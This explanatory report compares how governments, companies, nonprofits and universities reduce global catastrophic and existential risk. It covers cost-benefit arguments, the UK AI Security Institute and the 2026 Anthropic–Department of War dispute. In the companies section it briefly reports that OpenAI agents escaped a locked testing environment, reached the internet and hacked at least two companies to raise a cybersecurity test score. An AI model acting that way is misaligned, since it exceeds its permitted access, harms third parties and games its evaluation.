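# How well universities, governments, nonprofits and companies can reduce catastrophic risk

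## The risks, the institutions and the work to be done

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that seriously harms humanity worldwide, such as a nuclear war, a severe pandemic or a large asteroid impact. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Governments, companies, nonprofits and universities do most of the work of reducing these risks. Researchers disagree about which of them does it best. Some think that is the wrong question, because different parts of the work call for different institutions.

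### What counts as a catastrophe

Definitions of catastrophic and existential risk vary, which matters when somebody claims to have reduced either. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could significantly harm or set back civilisation at the global scale, and limits existential risk to extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term "existential risk", defines it more broadly in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), where he includes a collapse from which the survivors never recover.

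*Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the UN's disaster office and the International Science Council, collects the main proposals for defining "catastrophic" with a number. One early threshold was 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of losses. The Global Challenges Foundation, a nonprofit, proposed the death of a tenth of the world's population, and a later group of researchers raised that to a quarter. Whether anyone alive has seen such an event depends on the threshold. COVID-19 may well pass the first one, since it killed 7 million people by the lower count and perhaps 20 million by the higher. A tenth of today's population is more than 800 million people, about forty times the higher COVID-19 count. Even the 1918 influenza, at the top estimate of 100 million deaths, killed only 5.4% of the world's population at the time.

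As shorthand, many researchers define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least ten per cent of the world's population. Almost no past events meet that threshold, so the evidence on how well institutions reduce catastrophic risk has to come from smaller disasters, near misses and risks that shrank before they caused a disaster.

The American statute's examples of catastrophic risk are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which Congress required, covers the same risks, with artificial intelligence as a separate category.

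Asteroids are probably the best understood of these risks. According to the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), an asteroid 1.5 kilometres across would likely kill about a tenth of the world's population, and one 10 kilometres across could kill everyone. But asteroids of 10 kilometres hit only about once in 100 million years, and NASA believes it has found all of them. Estimates of the effects of nuclear war are very uncertain, but in one model, smoke from an exchange of 4,000 weapons cools the planet by about 8°C and stops farming for four or five years. With climate change, the existential concern is extreme warming rather than the most likely amount. Eventual warming lags emissions by 25 to 50 years, so waiting for proof before cutting emissions commits the world to more warming.

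Natural pandemics are limited because a germ that kills its hosts too quickly runs out of them. Beckstead and Ord (2014) warn in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* that bioengineering could remove this limit. In 2001, Australian researchers modified mousepox, which does not normally kill mice, and accidentally produced a strain with a 60% fatality rate, even in mice immune to the original. Artificial intelligence is also a risk because developers might build a system more capable than people and fail to control it, and because AI might help people make weapons.

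Beckstead and Ord also explain why most of the concern is about human-made risks. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1-in-500 chance of wiping them out in each century, their odds of surviving this long would be below 2%, so the true chance is probably lower than 1 in 500. Nuclear weapons have a record of only about eighty years, and synthetic viruses and advanced AI have even less of one. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025) also concludes that extinction from natural threats is extremely unlikely and that the risk from human-made threats is far more uncertain.

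Estimates for the human-made risks therefore rest on judgment. Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, with AI the largest risk at one in ten. Critics object that these are subjective guesses. Sundaram and Mani cite one such criticism, in which Mani and a co-author put the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption this century as high as one in six. Ord's figure for volcanoes is one in 10,000, but it covers only existential catastrophes, and humanity could recover from an eruption that wrecked much of civilisation. An institution that wants to spend where the danger is greatest still has to start from estimates like these.

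### Four kinds of institution

Universities, governments, nonprofits and companies differ in where their money comes from, who can remove their leaders, what they can make others do, and what their staff must achieve to be promoted.

| | Money | Who can replace the leaders | Powers | What earns promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Taxes and borrowing | Voters or a legislature; in an autocracy, the ruling party or the army | Taxing, legislating, inspecting, punishing, using force | Seniority, serving ministers well, avoiding blame |
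| Company | Customers, investors and lenders | The board, which shareholders usually elect | Control of its own products, staff and data | Revenue, finished products, lower costs |
| Nonprofit | Donations, grants and contracts; for many foundations, an endowment | The board, which often picks its own successors | None over outsiders, but it can publish, persuade, sue and pay for work | Grants and campaigns won, standing with funders |
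| University | Tuition, public funds, research grants, endowment | Trustees, the state or, in some places, the academics | Awarding degrees, granting tenure, running its own laboratories | Publications, citations and research grants |

This report groups international bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO) with governments, because states create and direct them. A nonprofit is any private organisation that does not distribute profit, including charities, campaign groups, independent research institutes and grant-making foundations. Many private universities also fit this definition, but tenure and academic publishing affect their staff's work so much that they need a separate row. Promotion matters alongside money and law because it steers the daily work of people who never meet a minister, a shareholder or a donor, but an official who has prevented a pandemic has very little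 evidence of it to show a promotion board.

Many organisations fit more than one row. In *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* (2018), Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh thank two nonprofits, the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, for funding a conference organised by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The centre's researchers are academics, but much of their programme can depend on a foundation renewing a grant. The charter of a public benefit company, such as the AI developer Anthropic, obliges its directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, but the company still needs investors and customers. The US government owns the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which calculates the orbits of hazardous asteroids, but Caltech, a private university, manages it.

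The American risk assessment is also a hybrid. Congress required it from the Department of Homeland Security, which asked the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center to do the analysis. RAND, a nonprofit, operates the center. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) wrote the assessment. The mandate and the money were public but the authors worked for RAND, so there is no single answer to whether government or the nonprofit sector produced it. For hybrids, it is usually better to ask the table's four questions one at a time than to argue over the label.

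### The jobs

Reducing a risk involves at least eight jobs. Somebody has to discover it, assess how likely and how bad it is, warn the people who can act, build defences, make rules, enforce them, respond when something goes wrong, and help the world recover.

With the asteroid 2024 YR4, astronomers got through the early jobs in a few months. They found it in late 2024, and the estimated chance of a collision with Earth soon passed 1%. This prompted the International Asteroid Warning Network, which has more than 70 signatories, to share information with governments and organise further observations. By April 2025, those observations had ruled out a collision, as Sundaram and Mani recount. At least a prototype defence existed, because NASA had deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into another asteroid in 2022 and changed that asteroid's path.

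Few other hazards have an international response as coordinated as the one for asteroids. The Global Challenges Foundation's report *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* criticizes the lack of comparable mechanisms elsewhere, according to a summary by the World Academy of Art and Science. States banned biological weapons in a convention that came into force in 1975, but they have added little to the rules since, and the convention has no verification regime. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, as Russia, a permanent member with a veto, did in 2022. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency has inspectors for civil nuclear sites. In a pandemic, the international response begins when the head of the WHO declares an emergency, but the recommendations that follow are not legally binding, and during COVID-19 countries mostly acted on their own.

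Institutional capacity is an institution's ability to get a job done. It consists of money, expertise, legal powers, access, credibility and incentives, and different jobs need very different mixes of these. A telescope survey needs money and astronomers but hardly any legal power, while an inspector at a weapons plant needs the legal power to enter.

### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), sort the same work by the point at which it stops a disaster. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe happens at all. Response keeps a catastrophe from growing into a global one. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. A risk has to get through all three layers to kill everyone, so the probability is a product:

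P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(global, given a catastrophe) × P(extinction, given a global catastrophe)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three factors are 10%, 20% and 5%. The chance of extinction is then their product, 1 in 1,000, and halving any one factor reduces it to 1 in 2,000. Percentage points are a bad guide to how much a change helps, because taking five points off the first factor halves the risk, taking them off the second cuts it by a quarter, and taking them off the third eliminates it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which factor one can halve the most times with a given budget.

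For a large asteroid, the middle factor is close to 100%, because the damage is global almost at once and little can be done about that. Money should therefore go to deflecting the asteroid beforehand and to food supplies for afterwards. For risks that each layer has a decent chance of stopping, a big enough budget should cover all three, since the cheap improvements in any one layer run out. A small budget may do better in a single layer. The formula also leaves out side effects between layers. For example, travel restrictions that slow a pandemic might also slow research on a treatment.

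Who can strengthen a layer of defence depends on the kind of risk. For prevention, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues separate dangers that a small group can set off, such as a laboratory leak or a false alarm in a missile-warning system, from those that require the actions of whole populations, such as greenhouse warming. The people creating a risk often have the most leverage over it, so companies, laboratories and armed forces have a part in prevention even if nobody sees protecting humanity as their job. Speed matters a great deal when responding to a catastrophe. If infections double every five days, a delay of fifteen days means eight times as many.

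Resilience is the most scattered of the three. *No Place to Hide*, a review of which regions could best withstand different catastrophes, finds no place that is resilient to all of them. Australia does well against the widest range but would need continued trade and international cooperation.

### Why everyone is expected to do too little

Safety from global catastrophe is a global public good. It benefits everyone in the world, including those who did not pay, and one country's safety does not use up another's. Economic theory predicts that self-interested actors will supply too little of such a good, and the reasoning is short. Let B be the benefit of some programme to the whole world, s the share of it that one actor receives, and c the cost. An actor that considers only its own interest will pay for the programme alone if

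sB > c

while the world as a whole gains whenever B > c. Between those two conditions lies a great deal of work that is worth doing and that nobody has a selfish reason to do.

Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and is worth $200 billion to the world. A country that receives 4% of the benefit, or $8 billion, would lose $2 billion by paying for the programme alone, so it refuses, and the world forgoes a net gain of $190 billion. Only a country with a share above 5% would go ahead by itself. If 25 countries with equal shares split the bill, each would pay $400 million for $8 billion of benefit, but each would do better still if the other 24 paid. A government can tax citizens who would rather not contribute, but agreements between countries are voluntary, as the Global Priorities Project observes.

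Companies face a harsher version of this problem. A company earns money only from what it can charge for, and it cannot protect one customer from nuclear winter without also protecting the neighbours. Universities gain publications and prestige, which depend on what journals and grant panels want and may have little relation to B.

The theory fits donors poorly, since they often give without expecting any return. Even slight altruism can change the result. In the example above, the country would pay for the whole programme if its citizens valued a dollar of benefit to foreigners at a little over one cent. But people do not reliably give more when more is at stake. The Global Priorities Project describes a 1992 experiment in which three groups said what they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

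Those who create risks also have too little incentive to be cautious, because much of the harm would fall on others. An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who acts. A laboratory that runs a dangerous experiment keeps the credit and any patents, but if the experiment caused a pandemic, almost everyone who died would be outside the laboratory. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention insurance as one way to make risk-takers pay for the expected damage. Regulation is another, but Beckstead and Ord expect it to struggle because regulators and industries bear its costs and notice them, while its benefits are spread across many people and are mostly invisible.

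Most of the people who would benefit from preventing extinction do not exist yet, so they cannot vote or buy anything. Bostrom concludes that even a world government, which would end free riding between countries, might capture only a small fraction of the benefit. On one of his more conservative estimates, Earth could still support 10 million billion human lives, more than a million times the number of people alive today. That number is persuasive only to people who value future lives as much as present ones, and it matters much less for catastrophes that humanity would survive. Even so, the people who could fund prevention now have reasons to look no further ahead than the next election or financial report.

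None of this makes failure certain. Nearly every state has ratified the Montreal Protocol, which controls chemicals that harm the ozone layer and came into force in 1989, even though it had no central enforcement body and the generation that bore the costs will not live to see many of the benefits. Public goods also differ in how many contributors they need. Bostrom notes that any state with a space industry could build an asteroid defence for the whole planet, whereas a single defector could undo an agreement to give up a dangerous technology.

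## The case for governments

Unlike companies, nonprofits and universities, governments can tax, inspect and punish others, and can sign treaties. Without these powers, some of the eight jobs, especially enforcement, hardly get done.

Governments also have a reason to use those powers early. People normally learn to manage a new technology from its accidents, but Beckstead and Ord point out that nobody can learn about existential catastrophes by trial and error. They conclude that governments must investigate and prepare for such threats while the evidence is still speculative. Engineering a virus takes far less equipment and knowledge than building a nuclear weapon, and a single undetected terrorist group may one day be able to do it. Their answer includes an intelligence service to find out who is misusing the technology, and no charity or university could run one.

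Many of the proposals in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) also need a state to carry them out. Shulman and Thornley list several in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*. Ord proposes taking American long-range missiles off hair-trigger alert and restarting the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. He also proposes raising the budget for implementing the Biological Weapons Convention to $80 million a year and letting its staff investigate suspected breaches. A rich foundation could provide the $80 million, but only states can give investigators the right to enter.

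The other half of the case is about money. In *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, argued for applying cost-benefit analysis to catastrophic risks. Shulman and Thornley cite the book as a precedent and work out what such an analysis would justify.

### A calculation from ordinary rules

The best-known argument for spending heavily on catastrophic risk comes from longtermists, people particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well. It is based on the vast number of future lives that Bostrom estimated. Shulman and Thornley think this argument would justify measures too extreme for a democracy. A government that accepted it might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies, and voters would remove it from office. The two therefore leave future generations out of their case and value preventing American deaths in a catastrophe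 as US agencies already value preventing deaths on the road.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, which is far above the usual threshold of a tenth of the population. From Ord they take the chances over the next hundred years: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

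1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

A constant risk of 1.85% per decade adds up to 17% over a century. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until about 2035, so if a catastrophe kills at least 5 billion people before then, each person's chance of dying in it is at least 5 in 9. The average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe during the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

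They then price a programme to reduce the risk.

| Part of the programme | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic measures from the Biden administration's 2023 budget request, extended to ten years | $176.4 billion |
| A "nucleic acid observatory" that looks for new pathogens in waterways and wastewater | $122.4 billion |
| The Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | $10 billion |
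| AI safety and governance | $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

Shulman and Thornley round the programme's total cost up to $400 billion over the decade, or about $120 per American per year. They judge that the programme would cut the risk of catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85% to 1.75%. Each American's risk of death would then fall by 0.055 percentage points, saving an expected 181,500 lives in a population of 330 million.

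To put a price on those lives they use the value of a statistical life, which agencies infer mostly from the extra pay that people accept for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 10,000, then together they would pay $7 million to save one of their number on average. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 is $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Shulman and Thornley take the bottom of the range. They also assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end of the decade, and they discount at 7% a year, the highest rate that federal guidance asks agencies to use:

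181,500 × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The benefit exceeds the cost by almost $250 billion. Americans who are alive now would gain about 80% of the life-years saved, and their share of the benefit, $517 billion, is enough to cover the cost. Although the United States has only about 4% of the world's people, its share of the benefit is large enough to justify paying for the whole programme (sB > c), so free riding by other countries is no reason to refuse. A programme that cost $1 trillion for the same cut in risk would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition.

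Those inputs are cautious. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is that the programme would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points rather than 0.1. With the $11.8 million figure and a 3% discount rate, the benefit would be about $8 trillion, more than twenty times the cost.

A government that relied on standard cost-benefit analysis would spend little on refuges, the large shelters from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, because they would save hardly anyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund them according to what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. At $5 per American per year, the budget would be $1.65 billion annually, which they think is enough to build extensive refuges. They argue that a longtermist government would spend far more but reduce existential risk only slightly further, because the most effective measures already pass a standard cost-benefit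 test.

### How much rests on the probabilities

The least well supported number is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it with a thought experiment in which the programme would have to prevent a catastrophe in 1 of every 1,000 worlds that fit what we know about ours, which they call a low bar. On their cautious inputs, the programme breaks even at about 1 in 1,600, so it would still be worthwhile if its effect were somewhat smaller than they assume, but not if it were much smaller.

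How easily the programme passes a cost-benefit test also depends on how much risk there is to remove. A cut of 0.1 points is about a twentieth of 1.85%, so suppose the programme removes a twentieth of whatever the true risk is, spread evenly over the three threats. Replacing Ord's 10% for AI with 5%, the median answer in a survey of machine-learning researchers, lowers the benefit to about $460 billion, and the programme still passes. If AI poses no catastrophic risk, the benefit falls to about $280 billion and the programme fails, even if its cost excludes the money for AI safety. It would pass again on the best guess of a 0.5-point cut. The cautious version of the case looks designed to persuade sceptics, but it depends on taking AI risk fairly seriously.

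The nuclear figure is open to dispute too. The calculation treats every full-scale nuclear war as killing at least 5 billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocks the sun. Some scientists doubt that the climate effects would be so severe, and Shulman himself thinks this kind of nuclear winter is less likely than the estimate behind that death toll implies.

But the pandemic measures account for about 94% of the itemised cost, and a separate argument for them doesn't depend on forecasting anything unprecedented. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred roughly once a century, a risk of 1% a year. Reducing that risk to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, only slightly more than the roughly $30 billion the pandemic measures cost. The one-fifth reduction is again a judgment, but the estimates of frequency and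 damage are based on experience. This argument is the more persuasive one for most of the spending, while the broader calculation matters most for AI and nuclear war, where the proposed sums are small.

Neither argument shows that governments will spend the money, or spend it well. The United States spent roughly $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019. After COVID-19, Congress dropped $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention from a large spending bill, and a separate pandemic law added only about $2 billion. Shulman and Thornley attribute this partly to politicians' incentives, since voters seldom reward preparedness. They expect people outside government, including longtermists, to pressure politicians to act.

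### What states have built

Several governments have set up formal processes for identifying risks. Britain has published a National Risk Register since 2008, based on a classified assessment. Officials score each risk by its likelihood and by the impact of a reasonable worst case. In the 2025 edition, they looked two years ahead for malicious acts and five for everything else. These periods suit floods, power cuts and even pandemics, though they give little weight to a danger that is small in any five years but very large over a century.

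The American system covers a longer period. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of the U.S. Code, requires the Department of Homeland Security to give Congress expert estimates of catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. The department must list even very unlikely threats and say whether the total risk will probably rise or fall over the next ten years. The first report, the RAND assessment, was due in December 2023. The department published it about ten months late, according to The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), which also notes that the Act had bipartisan support. RAND found that global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably keep increasing over the next decade, except for the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes.

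The next report is not due until 2033. A decade between assessments is far too long for AI, though it is fine for volcanoes. More practically, the Act also orders officials to add to federal emergency plans a strategy for meeting the population's basic needs after a catastrophe, including one that knocks out several kinds of critical infrastructure for a long time.

Since then the administration has changed direction. A White House order of March 2025 called for a National Risk Register within 240 days, and the White House published its *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) in June 2026. According to the consultant Mary Scott Nabers' *White House plan targets stronger infrastructure, disaster preparedness* (2026), the strategy moves federal agencies from preparing for every possible threat to preparing for the most significant ones. This could help or hinder preparation for catastrophic risks,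 depending on whether officials rank threats by severity or by likelihood. The March order also treats preparedness as mainly a job for states and localities, which makes much more sense for a hurricane, when neighbouring states can send help, than for a pandemic that strikes all fifty states at once.

Congress can require a risk assessment by law, but the work after that depends on the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which shares responsibility for carrying out the Act and is in a weak position. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026), President Trump called for dissolving FEMA in its current form on the fourth day of his second term, and the agency has reported staff losses and too little disaster money. The Government Accountability Office's *Disaster Risk* (2026) found that FEMA had only partly followed leading practices for risk assessment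 in its National Risk Index.

Britain's AI Security Institute is the clearest example of a government building expertise in a new field. The government founded it in 2023, and it is now part of the science ministry, DSIT. The institute says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, many of them from AI companies, universities and nonprofits. It tests leading models before their release, has priority access to publicly funded supercomputers and can award more than £15 million in research grants. DSIT says in its annual report for 2025 to 2026 that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. The institute shows no sign of facing the cuts that threaten FEMA, but its budget is less than a tenth of the roughly $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley allot to AI.

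The institute's early tests found some signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in controlled experiments, and found no harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In July 2026 the institute's researchers warned that evaluations run with little computing power may understate how dangerous a model is in cyberattacks, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A regulator with a small budget could therefore pass a model that a well-funded attacker would find very useful.

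In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published a study of protein-design models that anyone can download. The researchers found that leaving dangerous data out of training makes these models safer with little damage to their other abilities, but that further training by a user may undo the protection. A government needs to know about this weakness when deciding whether to rely on the safeguard, and a developer has less reason to publicize it.

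The institute gets its access through agreements with developers, so it does not rely on the state's distinctive power to compel them. A nonprofit could negotiate similar agreements, but the institute also has secure funding, links to the intelligence agencies and direct contact with ministers. It is unclear how much these advantages would help if a developer stopped cooperating.

### States as a source of danger

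The most obvious objection to the case for governments is that states built the nuclear weapons and ran most of the biological weapons programmes of the twentieth century. No company or charity has ever taken as great a risk with so many lives as governments did in the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war during the crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even", a remark that Beckstead and Ord quote.

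The figures in Shulman and Thornley's calculation imply that removing nuclear war would lower the century's risk from 17% to about 13%. Nuclear war's true contribution could be much larger or smaller. One estimate they cite puts the annual chance of a war between the United States and Russia growing out of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis at 0.02% to 0.5%, a 25-fold range. They also observe that leaders often have selfish incentives for brinkmanship. The officials who are supposed to weigh expected deaths may therefore benefit personally from taking risks with people's lives.

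Defenders of governments reply that this is why the work has to go through governments. Only the owners of the missiles can take them off alert, dismantle them or let inspectors count them. Campaigners and scientists can only press for such steps. The defenders are right that governments are indispensable, but that doesn't make governments trustworthy, and progress that depends on them can be temporary. For example, Shulman and Thornley list the extension of New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, among the recommendations that the Biden administration took up, but that extension ran only to February 2026.

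### The dispute over Anthropic

States can also use their powers against people who are trying to be careful. Critics of the US government consider its 2026 dispute with Anthropic an example.

The Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, used Anthropic's AI model Claude under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. While those terms applied, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025 it began insisting that the company allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. These facts come mostly from the U.S. District Court for the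 Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In early March the department issued formal designations under two separate procurement laws.

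The government's argument is partly about democracy and partly about reliability. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said such decisions belong to the commander-in-chief and the American people rather than to technology executives. In a memo, the department warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders uncertain whether an essential tool will work.

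Anthropic replied that it recognised the department's authority over military decisions and had never objected to a particular operation. It said the restrictions were only terms in a contract, and that it could not see how the department used Claude or alter or switch off a model once the department had it. It said it had offered to help the department move to another supplier. The company believed the government was punishing it for its public statements about AI safety.

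The first ruling largely favored Anthropic. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company's speech and had not given it a fair hearing first. She also found that the designation before her did not fit the law it relied on, which concerns an adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system. The department could choose another supplier but could not impose such broad penalties. Lin doubted that officials feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the official who wrote the memo had emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

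On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one. The majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a detailed account on a small website, quotes more of the opinion. The law in this case covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that good intentions make no difference. Anthropic argued that it cannot change a model after delivery, but the majority answered that the department will need new versions, which the company shapes in training.

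The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently, so the courts could disagree about the designations without contradicting each other. But they do conflict on free speech, since Lin found that the government was retaliating against criticism, while the appeals court held that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

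Defenders of governments can fairly point out that someone has to decide how an army uses AI, and that voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. They can also point out that judges are part of the state, and that one of them struck down much of what the president and Hegseth had done. The two disputed uses of AI were not global catastrophes in themselves, so the episode is only indirect evidence about catastrophic risk.

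The case does show that officials who can force a reckless developer to add a safeguard can also press a cautious one to remove it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that was open about its restrictions. Bot Mutiny reports her warning that whoever replaces Anthropic will face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking designation as a threat to national security.

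## The case for companies

The best argument for giving companies a leading part in reducing catastrophic risk is that the people who build a technology determine much of how it will behave before any regulator, charity or professor sees it. Anthropic, for example, shapes each new version of Claude in training, a fact the appeals court relied on when it upheld one of the designations of the company.

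Companies also know their own technology best. An AI developer can watch a model throughout its training, read the records of failed experiments and see how customers try to misuse the product. AI companies argue that safety research needs the most capable models. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that these problems are hard to study without such systems. OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have much influence over the technology's effects. Lawfare quotes Anthropic calling its strategy "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming anyway, the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave the frontier to others.

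The bet looks worse if Anthropic's success brings powerful AI sooner. Safety researchers may also need access to the best models, but they don't have to work for the companies that own them. In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, with offices, badges and laptops. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The evaluators' access would still depend on the company's permission.

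Companies can act within days. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A legislature would have needed months to order the same pause. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also describes political institutions as slow, but he argues for new legislation rather than for leaving companies alone.

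Finally, companies have money. Anthropic was worth $965 billion in June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Shulman and Thornley propose that the US government spend $10 billion on AI safety over a decade, which is about 1% of Anthropic's valuation. A company can turn part of its valuation into cash by selling shares, and no legislature has to approve its safety budget. Companies already do a large share of AI safety research.

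*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who judged developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies the most responsible for dealing with AI's risks, and users and the general public the most exposed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's control over models, access to information and ability to respond. That would give the developer most of the work before a model's release. But if the people who control a risk are not the ones most exposed to it, they need a reason other than their own safety to be careful.

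### Four incentives

Liability is the most direct incentive. If a court can make a company pay for the harm it does, that harm becomes one of the company's own costs instead of an externality. Insurers charge a risky company more, or refuse to cover a factory until it has sprinklers, so the company pays for the danger every year and not only after a fire.

Reputation matters to companies because an accident can scare away customers, investors and recruits. It can also influence their behavior when no accident has happened. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) cites research finding that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators.

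Customers demand safety most when they are the ones in danger. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, suggested to ABC News that people might define success in AI as they do for airlines, by whether they run on time and don't crash. Airline passengers will pay for safety because a crash could kill them. A bank that buys an AI model will pay to keep its data from leaking, but it has little reason to pay extra to stop a stranger from using the same model to design a virus.

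These incentives work well for harms that are fairly common, modest in size and easy to trace. They are all limited, though, because a company cannot lose more than it has.

### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay for the harm it might cause. The threat of a lawsuit then deters it too weakly, as Shavell (1986) explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $30,000 loses all of it whether an accident leaves him liable for $30,000 or $100,000, so the larger liability deters him no more than the smaller one.

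Take an invented company with $5 billion of assets and a project that has a 2% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. For $200 million, the company could cut that chance to 1%. The expected gain to society is

(2% − 1%) × $100 billion = $1 billion

so the money would be very well spent. But if the harm happens, the company can pay only $5 billion before it is bankrupt. Its own expected saving in damages is

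(2% − 1%) × $5 billion = $50 million

and it would lose $150 million by being careful. In general, a company that cares only about money will pay for a precaution if

(reduction in probability) × (its assets or the harm, whichever is smaller) > cost

This company would need assets of at least $20 billion before the precaution paid for itself. It bears 5% of the harm and ignores the other 95%. A country deciding whether to fund a global public good faces a similar problem.

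A company's incentive to take care also depends partly on the liability rule. The calculation above assumes strict liability, under which the company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. If a court would accept the $200 million precaution as proper care, buying it removes the company's whole expected liability, 2% of $5 billion, instead of half. The saving doubles to $100 million, which is still less than the price of the precaution, but a company with more than $10 billion would now buy it. Shavell shows that, in general, negligence rules give poorer companies a stronger incentive to take care.

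Shavell also distinguishes taking too little care from doing too much of a risky activity. An electric utility with $100 million of assets might skimp on safety at a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. It might also build the plant when a coal-fired one would have been better for everyone, because it ignores most of the expected damage when it compares the two. In *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997) likewise argue that companies able to escape liability through bankruptcy are unlikely to choose the best scale of operation for society.

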